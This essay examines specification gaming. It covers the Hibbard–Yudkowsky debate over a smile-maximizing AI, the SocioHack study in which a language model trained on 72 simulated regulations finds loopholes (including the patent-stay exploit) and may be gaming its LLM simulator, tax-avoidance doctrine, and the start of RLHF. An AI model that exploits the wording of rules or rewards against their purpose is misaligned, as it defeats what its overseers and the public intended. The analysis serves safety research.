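By 2006, Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. His 2004 revision proposed two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognized agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognized. Hibbard (2006), replying on the same mailing lists, accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do". He thought it would learn to do so because people agree on most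 classifications well enough to understand one another. He accepted that some cases would stay ambiguous, but considered the consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human very clear.

This is a better answer than the appeal to accuracy because people can supply the missing information by continuing to label new cases as the machine meets them. But the machine could then counterfeit agreement as well as smiles. Yudkowsky replied that it might mass-produce whatever its concept of agreement covered, such as tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". The revised design is also circular, because the recognizer is corrected by the same people it classifies as human. If it misclassifies something as human, that thing's responses will count in judging later cases.

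### The exchange with Shane Legg

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a more careful version of Hibbard's case in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that happy faces were a bad goal, too shallow for what the designers wanted, and that a superintelligent machine given that goal might well fill the world with them. But he argued that such a machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people, because intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. The tank network had learned from a few biased examples, whereas a superintelligence would draw on vast and varied information.

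Yudkowsky answered that no example belongs to only one deep abstraction. An apple, for instance, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good. He added that Legg's point counted against Hibbard, because a machine that clearly distinguishes smiles from happiness will pursue smiles if its reward depends on them.

The two then argued over whether a machine would form the category of human morality for its own purposes. Legg thought it would, because it would need to know about right and wrong to predict what people do. He had learned from the story of Socrates that hemlock is poisonous, without ever having seen the plant, and he thought a machine could learn about morality in the same way from soap operas, political debates and conversations about a friend's breakup.

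Yudkowsky granted that the machine would learn what people call right and what makes them say yes. But people also say yes because of drugs, bribes and arguments whose flaws they have missed. A machine whose only goal is to predict or manipulate them has no reason to distinguish those causes from the ones they would endorse on reflection. He compared this with a man who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. Predicting what the man will do requires knowing his belief, but not what is in the safe.

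Legg argued only about morality as people currently practice it, and his case there is strong. He thought a machine would probably go on to consider how morality might develop, but he called his reasons intuitive. He also said that having a good model of human ethics does not make a machine adopt those ethics as a goal. He hoped engineers could open up the machine's "brain", find its concepts of happiness or kindness, and connect them to its goals, which he suspected would not be very hard.

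### Which kind of exploit it is

The molecular smiley face is a semantic exploit. The recognizer accepts a picture of a smile when only a living person's smile should count, a mistake anyone can describe in ordinary words. The evidence is not misleading, since people who saw the same magnified image would recognize a drawing. A second recognizer trained on different photographs of people, still without drawings, would probably make the same mistake. The tank network instead relied on an artifact, the brightness of the sky, which has nothing to do with tanks. A machine that searched for the highest possible score might also find an artifact, some pattern that no person would take for a face.

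Better accuracy on ordinary photographs would show little about whether a recognizer would stop the molecular faces, for the same reason that a low average error rate did not protect the park. A recognizer that agreed with its makers on everything the machine could build would stop them, but Yudkowsky argues that ordinary training gives no assurance of such agreement.

Even that recognizer would not be enough. Yudkowsky imagined that Hibbard had given the machine a perfect concept of a human smile. Once it was powerful enough, the machine would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and copy them. The recognizer would identify these smiles correctly, but it would be a mistake to infer happiness from them. A judge with the right concept of happiness could make the same mistake after seeing only the face. Because the evidence is misleading, the remedy is more information about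 the person.

One reader of the post worried instead about a universe filled with genuinely happy humans. In that case the recognizer would be right about every one of them, and the fault would lie in maximizing only happiness. Hibbard had proposed safeguards in the objective itself. He wanted the machine to average happiness over people, so that it gains nothing by simply adding more of them, and to count the dead as maximally unhappy. Suppose nine people are at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and one is at 2, for an average of 7.4. If the machine kills the unhappy one and drops him from the count, the average rises to 8. If he stays in the count at 0, it falls to 7.2. Yudkowsky compared such adjustments to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That seems too harsh, since counting the dead does remove a motive for killing, but this safeguard works only if the recognizer is already right about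 who is happy and who is dead.

### Whether language models weaken the argument

Language models later acquired much of the understanding that Legg had predicted, well before superintelligence. The implications depend on which of three concepts is at issue. In the park example, the driver understands that the covered van is a vehicle, but the classifier at the gate applies a different concept, under which the van is not one. The firm is motivated by a third concept, the delivery of its parcels.

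Matthew Barnett's claim was mainly about the concept a judge applies. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be difficult to write down a function that people can inspect and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He did not accuse them of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, which is a separate question. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to being such a function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He accepted that this would not make an AI care about the answer.

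Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it prefers, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because more has to go into the preferences. He also added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay that Barnett had quoted, saying that the essay is about what an AI would have to want, not what it could predict.

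The older texts partly support both men. *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI paper by Soares, listed open problems in learning values from labelled examples and warned of a poor fit between human intentions and their formal specification. *Magical Categories* described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which is close to Barnett's reading. But the example of the wired faces in the same post shows that Yudkowsky did not think a correct category would be enough.

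For Hibbard's proposal, when a machine comes to understand human concepts matters more than who said what. If that happens only once the machine is superintelligent, its makers cannot use its understanding to build the reward. If a weaker machine can understand them, the makers can replace Hibbard's smile recognizer with a language model. One critic of Barnett objected that a program could just as well telephone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody would call that a solution. Another commenter answered that the person would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system whose decisions it judges.

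In 2024 TurnTrout, a commenter on *Magical Categories*, asked a language model the smiley-face question, and it answered correctly. He concluded that simple words do carry the meaning Yudkowsky had said they could not, and that counting possible concepts had revealed little about what networks learn. The second conclusion is fair, because the count alone does not show which concept a network will learn, and language models often learn one close to ours. The correct answer is weaker evidence about cases absent from training, because people had been writing about molecular smiley faces online since 2006.

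Perfect agreement with people may not be necessary. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that image models still make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, yet can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. He thinks an AI with somewhat alien motives might be similar, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with machines smarter than people. These image models are mostly used on pictures that nobody chose to deceive them, whereas a language model in place of Hibbard's recognizer would have to judge whatever the machine had found would score highest.

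## Loopholes in written rules: language models trained on 72 simulated regulations

Replacing a written rule with a learned predicate is worthwhile only if the written rule has serious gaps. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, measured how many such gaps a language model finds. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulations, and trained a model to score well under each one without telling it to look for loopholes. They use the term "societal hacking" for strategies that comply with the rules but defeat their purpose. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 460*, says everyone else would call it gaming the system.

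### How the simulation works

Thirty-two of the environments are historical. For each one, the researchers took a real regulation whose loopholes people had found and regulators had later closed, such as the American rule on when company insiders may sell their shares. They removed the later amendments, gave the model the old text, and kept the amendments as an answer key. In another 20 environments, which are synthetic, they planted loopholes of known types, such as a threshold that people have a reason to stay just below. For the last 20, which are fictional, they rewrote the synthetic ones as fantasy, with a "restoration sanctum" in place of a hospital, so that the model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

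The model being trained is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. It reads the regulation, the scoring rubric and the patches so far, then writes a plan in ordinary language. It does not see the list of possible actions or the fixed description of their results. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator. It identifies the actions in the plan, works out their results from the description, and adds up the points. On social media, for instance, the rubric gives 1 point per thousand views and deducts 100 for a suspended account.

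In each round, the model produces six plans. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. Any other plan gets a base reward of 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 for its rank among the round's valid plans. A variant of GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model. After the round, Gemini writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the list given to the model in the next round. A standard run lasts 10 rounds, or 60 plans.

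No step in this loop checks whether a plan defeats the regulation's purpose. The model has to satisfy only the wording of the rule and its patches, much like the delivery firm when the park had a list of vehicles and no classifier.

### A drug-patent rule, its exploit and its patch

One historical environment reconstructs the Hatch–Waxman Act, the American law on how generic drugs reach the market. Under the Act, a drug company that sues a generic competitor over a patent can delay the competitor's approval for 30 months. The original text did not limit the company to one such delay. A company could therefore sue again over another patent and gain another 30 months, and each delay met the conditions in the text.

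The first patch in the training run closed this loophole. Congress had done the same in 2003 by allowing only one 30-month stay for each generic application. The next patches dealt with settlements in which the patent holder pays the competitor to stay off the market, a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches limited the number of lawsuits per drug and the extra protection a company could gain by reformulating an old drug. Bills before Congress would set similar limits, but none had passed as of 2026.

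Liu and colleagues present this order only as a tendency, because reward, not history, guides the search. Gemini wrote the patches, and its training data very probably covered the reforms of 2003 and 2013. Some of the resemblance to real legislation may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge of those reforms rather than from the exploits.

### Results against the baselines

The main measure is recall, the share of real amendments that at least one of the model's strategies matches. Precision is the share of strategies that match some amendment. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and use the same number of plans. The first draws all plans at once, the second prompts the model again after each new patch, and the third creates new plans from the best earlier ones.

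| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical regulations, with a recall of 61.25% and a precision of 90.85%. But the untrained model reached a recall of 53.75% when it wrote all its plans at once. Most of the rediscovery therefore required only a goal and enough attempts, without training. Clark found the high scores unsurprising and described the tasks as basically tests of capability with a dash of grey morality.

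The regulations in the historical set and their loopholes are public, so the model may have been remembering some of them. The fictional set guards against this, and there reinforcement learning scored 8.5 points below the single large sample. Liu and colleagues explain that each planted environment has one concentrated loophole, which leaves little for repeated search to add. They also report that a model trained only on the historical regulations found more of the planted loopholes than a model trained on the planted environments, by over 15 points at its best checkpoint, which counts against memory alone as the explanation.

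Four other open-weight models trained the same way recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments, so the behavior isn't limited to one model.

The claim that the model also found new loopholes is weaker. Liu and colleagues count a strategy as novel if it matches no known amendment, which was true of 12.8% of the historical strategies after they removed near-duplicates. These strategies count as misses in the precision figure. An unmatched strategy may be a real discovery or a plan that would never work, and only Gemini's feasibility ratings help distinguish the two. On the historical set, those ratings averaged 2.80 out of 4 for reinforcement learning and 2.78 for repeated prompting.

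### Why patching did not settle down

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five of the historical regulations to see whether patching would eventually stop the model from finding loopholes. The model kept finding them, including 65 under the airline-ticket rules, where Gemini wrote 54 patches, and 64 under the drug-patent rules, where it wrote 58. Under the basketball league's salary cap, the model found only 12.

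The payoffs followed a different pattern from the counts. The best score for airline tickets came in the first round, before any new patch, the best for credit cards in the second, and the best for drug patents in round 12. In these three cases, further patching left the model with exploits worth less than its best early one, as successive repairs did at the park gate. For government purchasing, however, the best score came in round 50. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the five environments. That could mean that the patches had almost closed the loopholes in those regulations, but one round is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues report that late, low-scoring plans often kept the old exploit and described it in more compliant language.

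They attribute this to how the patches were written. Many patches blocked the visible expression that had earned the points but not the underlying mechanism. The model could then satisfy the new wording and keep using the same mechanism, as it did with drug patents and credit cards.

Human regulators get caught in the same cycle. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *can we rely on law*, traces it through American export controls on AI chips. After the government limited the speed of connections between chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limit. The government set a new limit in 2023, Nvidia made another compliant chip, the H20, and a licensing scheme followed in 2025. When regulators extended trade restrictions to firms at least 50% owned by a listed company, shell companies appeared with 49.9% ownership, so listed companies could still evade the restrictions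 through subsidiaries they controlled.

The essay's author is more optimistic about the outcome than the simulation might suggest, pointing out that a regulator can forbid everything it has not licensed, or spend months testing a draft with better models than the regulated firms have. Liu and colleagues also propose testing a rule with their method before it takes effect, with human experts checking what it finds.

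### Penalties, training controls and self-critique

Under heavier penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative item in the rubrics by factors from 0 to 20, so the top setting raised the penalty for a suspended account from 100 points to 2,000. The increases probably had little effect because a penalty applies only when the simulator records a bad outcome, and a plan that stays within the text often avoids one, much as the covered van avoided the penalty at the park gate.

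They also tried several ways of restraining the training itself on three of the regulations, where the unrestrained model averaged 70% recall. Making the model's output less random lowered recall to 57% at the strongest setting. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior left recall between 67% and 73%. With only three regulations, differences of a few points mean little, but no setting came close to stopping the model's search for loopholes.

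Safety training did not stop the models from finding loopholes. A model may refuse an explicit request to hack a system and find a loophole, but it will look for high-scoring plans when the prompt mentions only the score. When asked afterwards whether its own strategies were exploitative, the model flagged 37% of them, with large differences between domains. This self-review is the study's closest equivalent to a purposive judge, and it missed most of the loopholes. However, the model was small and was reviewing its own work, so the figure doesn't show how a stronger, separate judge would do.

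### Whether the model exploited the rules or the simulator

The rewards came from a language model, Gemini, reading each plan. A plan could therefore score well because the regulation had a gap (a semantic exploit) or because the plan's wording led Gemini to credit it with actions or results it did not deserve (an artifact exploit of the simulator). Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that most of the exploits were semantic.

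The researchers first checked how the simulator turned plans into actions. Eight people reviewed 64 plans, two to a plan, and accepted the recorded actions as a reasonable reading in 115 of 128 judgments, or 89.8%. That figure includes 18 plans with no recorded action, all of which the reviewers accepted. Of the 46 plans with recorded actions, which matter most here, both reviewers accepted 34, or 74%. The reviewers did not see the results or the points that Gemini derived from the actions, so the check covers only the first of the simulator's three steps.

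Gemini also judged whether strategies matched real amendments. On 100 pairs of a strategy and an amendment, its verdict matched the human one 93 times, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.86. The two human annotators had agreed on only 83 pairs, and a third person settled the rest. In three of the seven errors, the judge counted a strategy as an exploit when it merely did what the amendment required, such as removing consent boxes that were already ticked. In the other four, it missed a real match, including a plan for an airline fleet made up entirely of nineteen-seat aircraft, which depended on lighter certification for planes with fewer than thirty seats.

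This is good evidence that the recall figure means roughly what it appears to mean. It resembles the relabelling test from the park, because informed people looked at the strategies and recognized the loopholes that regulators had closed. But the annotators judged only whether a strategy and an amendment concerned the same loophole, not whether the strategy deserved its score.

Finally, Liu and colleagues tested whether the policy model could predict the simulator's scoring. They took 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, in which one plan had earned points and the other had not, and asked the model which would score higher. It saw each pair in both orders and was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly favored whichever plan came first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies do not simply come from gaming the simulator's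 preferences.

The inference is weak for two reasons. First, training can fit a model to a judge's habits without enabling the model to describe them when asked. Second, the same reasoning would also count against the model having understood gaps in the regulations. If the simulator's scores do reflect those gaps, a model that understood them should have been able to pick the better plan, and it could not.

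A more direct test would score the same plans with a different simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports such a test for agents trained with a language model simulating the user. Rewards rose steadily during training, but when GPT-4.1 simulated the user instead, agents trained with a very predictable simulator improved at first and then got worse, because they had adapted to that simulator's patterns. More varied simulator replies reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues report no comparable test, and in their study Gemini was the simulator, the patch writer and the matching judge. If Gemini interprets a regulation wrongly, it may reward a plan that would fail in reality, write a patch against it, and then rate the plan as feasible. The real amendments are the only part of the evaluation that Gemini did not produce.

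Calling a loophole "semantic" is reasonable when the strategy matches an amendment, because regulators had already described the mistake in words. Strategies that match no amendment lack that support. Even for matched strategies, it is less certain that the loophole earned the points rather than some particular phrasing.

Some of the matched strategies are not purely semantic either. One plan for airline tickets exploited a gap in the rules by advising passengers who meant to skip part of their journey to bring only carry-on bags, since checked luggage goes on to the final destination. It also warned them not to link their frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings, which relies on misleading evidence because it hides the pattern from the airline. That plan alone matched nine of the ten amendments, so a single broad strategy can add a lot to recall. Real evasion also often combines gaps in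 the rules with misleading evidence. *can we rely on law* notes that the navies that designed warships around the interwar treaties' tonnage limits also misreported the tonnage.

The simulation also has no courts. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes a German project whose members used language models to find many previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. They observe that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. A court can also apply a deliberately vague standard where the written rule has a gap. In SocioHack, a plan that satisfies the text earns points immediately, but a real company would still have to defend it in court.

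## Tax avoidance: a deliberately vague standard applied by courts

American courts have been ruling on tax avoidance plans for about ninety years. A plan can satisfy every word of the tax code and still fail, because judges also apply a vague standard about the plan's real substance. The planners are skilled and well paid, and a single plan can be worth more than a hundred million dollars. Tax law is therefore a long-running test of whether judges can apply a vague standard against people who search for its limits.

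### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding in advance

Lawyers call a command a rule if the lawmaker decides what it requires before people act, and a standard if a judge or official decides afterwards. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to guess how a judge will apply them and the judge has to work out the answer in each case. The better choice therefore depends on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose writing a rule costs $1 million more than announcing a standard, and each case costs $500 more to decide under the standard. The rule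 is cheaper once there are more than 2,000 cases. On this reasoning, a lawmaker should write a rule for a deduction that millions of people claim and use a standard for a scheme that one company may try once.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule can be written to take as much into account as a judge would, so detail alone does not make a standard better. Against tax planners, a standard's main advantage is that the judge decides after they have committed to a scheme. In the simulated regulations, each patch came after the exploit had earned its points, and the model kept those points, whereas a court that rejects a tax scheme takes back the tax it saved.

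### *Gregory v. Helvering*

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which in turn owned 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. As Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering*, a law firm's summary, explains, she hoped to limit the tax that would follow if United sold the shares and paid her the proceeds as a dividend. She took a longer route:

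- On September 18, 1928, she had a new company set up, Averill Corporation.
- Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
- On September 24, Averill dissolved and handed her the Monitor shares, which she sold at once.

Averill never did any other business. Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a "reorganization" included a transfer of assets from one corporation to another if the first corporation or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory controlled Averill. Shareholders owed no tax when they received shares in a reorganization, so the Averill shares reached her tax-free. When Averill dissolved, she reported only a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate.

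Judge Learned Hand, in the appeals court, accepted that the facts might fit the dictionary definition of every term in the statute. But he wrote that the meaning of a sentence may be more than that of its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Fuller made much the same argument about the park rule two decades later.

The Supreme Court upheld Hand's decision. It accepted that people may lower their taxes by any means the law permits, set aside Gregory's tax motive, and considered whether she had done what the statute intended. It read the statute as covering companies that reorganize for a business reason. Averill existed only to pass the shares to Gregory, so the Court called the plan a transfer "masquerading as a corporate reorganization" and let the government tax her as if she had received a dividend.

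Gregory's plan exploited the wording of a written definition. She concealed none of its steps from the judges. They closed the gap by reading a condition about purpose into the definition. After 1935 a planner needed a business purpose or the appearance of one, and purpose is harder to observe than who controls a company's shares.

### The American test since 2010

Courts developed the economic substance doctrine out of *Gregory* and later cases, and in 2010 Congress wrote it into the tax code as section 7701(o). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explained the new section in a notice. Under the test set out in the IRS's *Interim Guidance under the Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2010), a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

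- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from that effect.

Some courts had been satisfied with either condition alone. Congress did not define "meaningful" or "substantial", but it did say that an expected profit counts only if its present value is substantial in relation to the tax benefit. If a scheme is expected to earn $50,000 before tax and save $10 million in tax, the profit is only 0.5% of the benefit and is very unlikely to qualify.

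The two conditions apply only where the doctrine is "relevant", and Congress told courts to decide relevance as if the section had never been enacted. Courts have since disagreed about what that instruction means. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two conditions (Tax Controversy 360, *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination*, 2025).

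Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, lost on this point in 2026. It had designed a four-step transaction called Project Soy, with help from the consulting firm Deloitte, around a timing mismatch in the 2017 tax law. The company aimed to treat $2.4 billion of taxable gain as a deductible dividend, according to Mondaq's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected*, a law firm's note. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. It conceded that the first three steps failed the economic substance test and argued only that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant. The Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, called this a narrow question.

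Two of the three judges ruled against the company, holding that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer seeks a benefit that Congress did not intend. In August, the court's judges voted 9–3 against rehearing the case, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026).

### The British rule and double reasonableness

Parliament created a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. The rule defeats arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes, but only if they are abusive. Under the Act, arrangements are abusive if entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". To decide this, a court considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangements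 exploit a shortcoming in the provisions.

Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a plan is unreasonable must still let it stand if someone else could reasonably defend it. Under this test, the park would probably ban the electric cargo cart, which 95% of informed people call a violation, and allow the bicycle with a trailer, which 30% call a violation. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the test depends on whether a view is reasonable, not on how many people hold it. Parliament in effect accepted more false passes in order to have fewer false alarms.

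The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must prove that the arrangements are abusive. It must normally also seek an opinion from an advisory panel of people from outside HMRC. The opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account, along with official guidance that the panel has approved. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion. In 2016, Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

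The test gives planners a reason to collect respectable opinions supporting a scheme, since real disagreement among experts is close to a defence. The panel makes such opinions less effective, because a court also hears from experts the planner did not choose.

### How planners responded

Some tax planners built a small profit into their schemes. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq bought Royal Dutch Petroleum stock just before a dividend and sold it back about an hour later. Compaq lost about $20.65 million on the resale and received a dividend of about $22.55 million, from which the Netherlands withheld about $3.38 million in tax. It claimed the Dutch tax as a credit and used the loss to offset other gains.

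Compaq's trade earned $1.9 million before the Dutch tax and lost almost $1.5 million after it, so whether it made a profit depends on how one counts the tax. The Tax Court counted the tax as an expense and ruled against Compaq, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2001. If the trade was abusive, as the Tax Court thought, this was a semantic exploit of the judges' own standard, because the appeals court defined "profit" in a way that let the trade pass. Even this vague standard needed fixing, and Congress responded in 2010 by directing the Treasury to write regulations that treat foreign taxes as an expense in appropriate cases.

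Other planners shaped the written record of their motives. After Liberty Global's defeat, the note on Mondaq advised companies to name a business "owner" for every transaction and to describe its business purpose consistently in memos, slides, letters, board papers and press releases. It also advised them to avoid project names that reveal a tax objective.

This advice covers different kinds of behavior. A company with a real business reason does nothing wrong by writing it down. A company that drops a scheme because it can't find such a reason has improved, in Miller and colleagues' sense. But a company that invents a reason to put on file produces misleading evidence. The advice about names is harder to classify. Removing a revealing name hides evidence of motive, but it may also protect an honest company from a judge who would react to an unfortunate joke.

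Planners also bought legal opinions. Before 2010, a taxpayer who had relied in good faith on professional advice could often avoid a penalty by showing "reasonable cause", so an opinion letter was worth paying for even if the scheme later failed. Buying opinions exploited the penalty rule more than the standard itself. The exploit was semantic, because "relied on advice" covered an opinion bought as insurance as well as an honest consultation. An opinion based on facts that the client had made up was also misleading evidence. Congress abolished the defence in 2010 for transactions without economic substance.

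Artifact exploits are harder to find. Stock phrases about business purpose in board minutes would be one if judges responded to them regardless of the facts. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study of more than a century of rulings on corporate tax abuse, found a clearer pattern in the rulings than most scholars had expected and showed how lawyers for either side could exploit the results. A company that uses such a pattern may just be learning what the law allows. But if the pattern reflects something irrelevant, such as judges happening to be more lenient in some kinds of case, the company has found an artifact.

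Liberty Global's argument about relevance is one of the semantic attempts. The company only had to persuade the judges that the standard did not apply to Project Soy, whether or not the project had a business purpose.

### Whether the standards reduced avoidance

Judges have used the standard to defeat many individual schemes, but *Gregory* did not stop a large market in tax shelters from developing. Rostain's *Sheltering Lawyers* describes the abusive shelters of the mid-1990s, which cost the Treasury tens of billions of dollars a year. Individual tax lawyers were deeply involved, although the organized tax bar supported reforms to restrain the market. The losses might have been larger without the doctrine, but neither the court decisions nor the revenue figure shows how much avoidance it prevented.

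Court records are poor evidence of deterrence. A scheme that a company abandoned on its lawyer's advice leaves no judgment, and neither does one that the IRS never noticed. The cases that reach a judge are mostly ones that both sides thought they might win. So the patterns in *Corporate Shams* help predict who wins in court, but they don't measure how many companies gave up a scheme or got away with one.

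Enforcement by the tax authority is just as hard to interpret. *Codified Economic Substance*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe, reports that in 2022 the IRS stopped requiring its staff to get executive approval before invoking the economic substance doctrine, and that use of the doctrine appears to have risen since. The IRS may be catching a larger share of the same schemes, or companies may be trying more of them.

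The 2010 change of law would be hard to use as a natural experiment on vague standards, because courts had applied some version of the doctrine since 1935, and the same Act tightened the test and raised the penalties. The new section applied to transactions from March 31 of that year, so a researcher could compare companies' tax payments before and after that date. But a fall in avoidance would show that the combined changes had worked, and would not isolate the effect of the vague standard.

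### Uncertainty, cost and official discretion

Business groups opposed the standard when Liberty Global asked for a rehearing. Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarizes their briefs. The US Chamber of Commerce and an association of fuel manufacturers argued that companies now risk penalties of 20% to 40% on routine transactions that comply with the tax code. The American Forest & Paper Association counted at least four competing tests for whether the standard is relevant to a transaction, from the trial court, the appeals court's majority, its dissenting judge and the Tax Court.

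The IRS has done little to reduce this uncertainty. In its 2010 notice, it refused to rule in advance on whether a transaction passes and said it did not intend to publish a list of the types of transaction the doctrine covers.

There is a good reason for the IRS to refuse some rulings. Otherwise, planners could submit draft after draft until it approved one, just as the delivery firm could test plans at the park gate until it opened. But the refusal also means that a company with no interest in the limits of the law can't find out whether it may go ahead with a merger.

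The complaint about competing tests is stronger because the disagreement serves no purpose. Congress or the Supreme Court could settle what "relevant" means and still let judges interpret "meaningful" and "substantial".

When the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the majority's test leaves too much discretion to courts and the government, who have to supply the clarity that taxpayers need. Internal controls can limit this discretion, but an agency that adopts them can also drop them. Mondaq's *Waiting for Guidance* describes a four-step approval process for IRS examiners who wanted to use the doctrine, and the IRS dropped the requirement for executive approval in 2022. The British panel is more secure because it rests on a statute.

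Other critics think the American standard is too weak. In *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, Choi (2022) reports that scholars have called the anti-abuse doctrines inconsistent and ineffective, and that some would prefer judges to rely on the purpose of each statute alone. Choi argues that purpose is not enough either, because some provisions have no specific purpose that seems to apply, and tax scholars then usually fall back on "general principles" of tax law. This can be awkward in a case like Project Soy, where Congress did enact the timing mismatch and a judge has to decide whether it meant to.

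### The safeguards around a judge

A court's main advantage over the camera at the park gate is that it can gather more evidence, which is the right kind of remedy when the evidence it already has is misleading. In a tax case, the parties have to hand over documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath. The trial judge in Liberty Global's case considered direct and circumstantial evidence of the company's motives and found no purpose except avoiding tax.

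The court also hears from government lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look for an invented purpose or a missing email, whereas nobody challenges the agent's account when a check receives nothing else. Judges publish their reasons, so others can find mistakes, but planners can also learn what to avoid next time. Other judges can correct errors on appeal, though an appeal can also let a doubtful scheme stand, as in Compaq's case.

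Penalties matter because a taxpayer who risks only the tax itself has nothing to lose by trying a scheme. Under the 2010 Act, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts and 40% otherwise. Suppose a scheme saves 100 in tax if it stands, but if a court rejects it, the taxpayer owes the 100 plus the penalty. Ignoring fees and interest, an undisclosed scheme is worth trying if the chance of rejection is below 100/140, or about 71%. The limit is about 83% with the 20% penalty and 62.5% with the British 60% penalty.

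These limits are high, because a scheme can be rejected only if the tax authority notices it. Even excellent judges will deter few planners if most schemes never reach them. The discount for disclosure helps less than it might. A planner who expects a 30% chance of rejection without disclosure gains by disclosing only if the chance with disclosure is below 35%.

Courts are thorough but slow. In *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), the Tenth Circuit upheld the IRS's refusal of a $78.5 million shelter loss from 1999. The partnership behind the shelter had already lost in a federal district court, and Scott and Audrey Blum had then lost in the Tax Court. The delay keeps planners from learning quickly which schemes work, but it also lets promoters sell a scheme for years before a court rejects it. The Blums' last argument was that the IRS had acted too late, and the judges held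 that they should have raised it in the earlier case. If it had succeeded there, the shelter might have paid off because of a missed deadline, without any judge accepting that it had economic substance.

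## Human raters in training: a robot's grasp and a flattering chatbot

A court can spend years on one tax scheme, but the people who rate an AI system's behavior during training often have seconds or minutes per case, and the system produces far more behavior than they could look at. Developers therefore usually use people's ratings to fit a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate new behavior, and train the system to get high predicted ratings. The system can then exploit the raters' mistakes or the reward model's mistakes in predicting their ratings.

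### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this approach needs surprisingly little human time. A person watches two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives the clips predicted rewards r₁ and r₂, and the method assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

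exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, while the agent learns to maximize predicted reward. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula.

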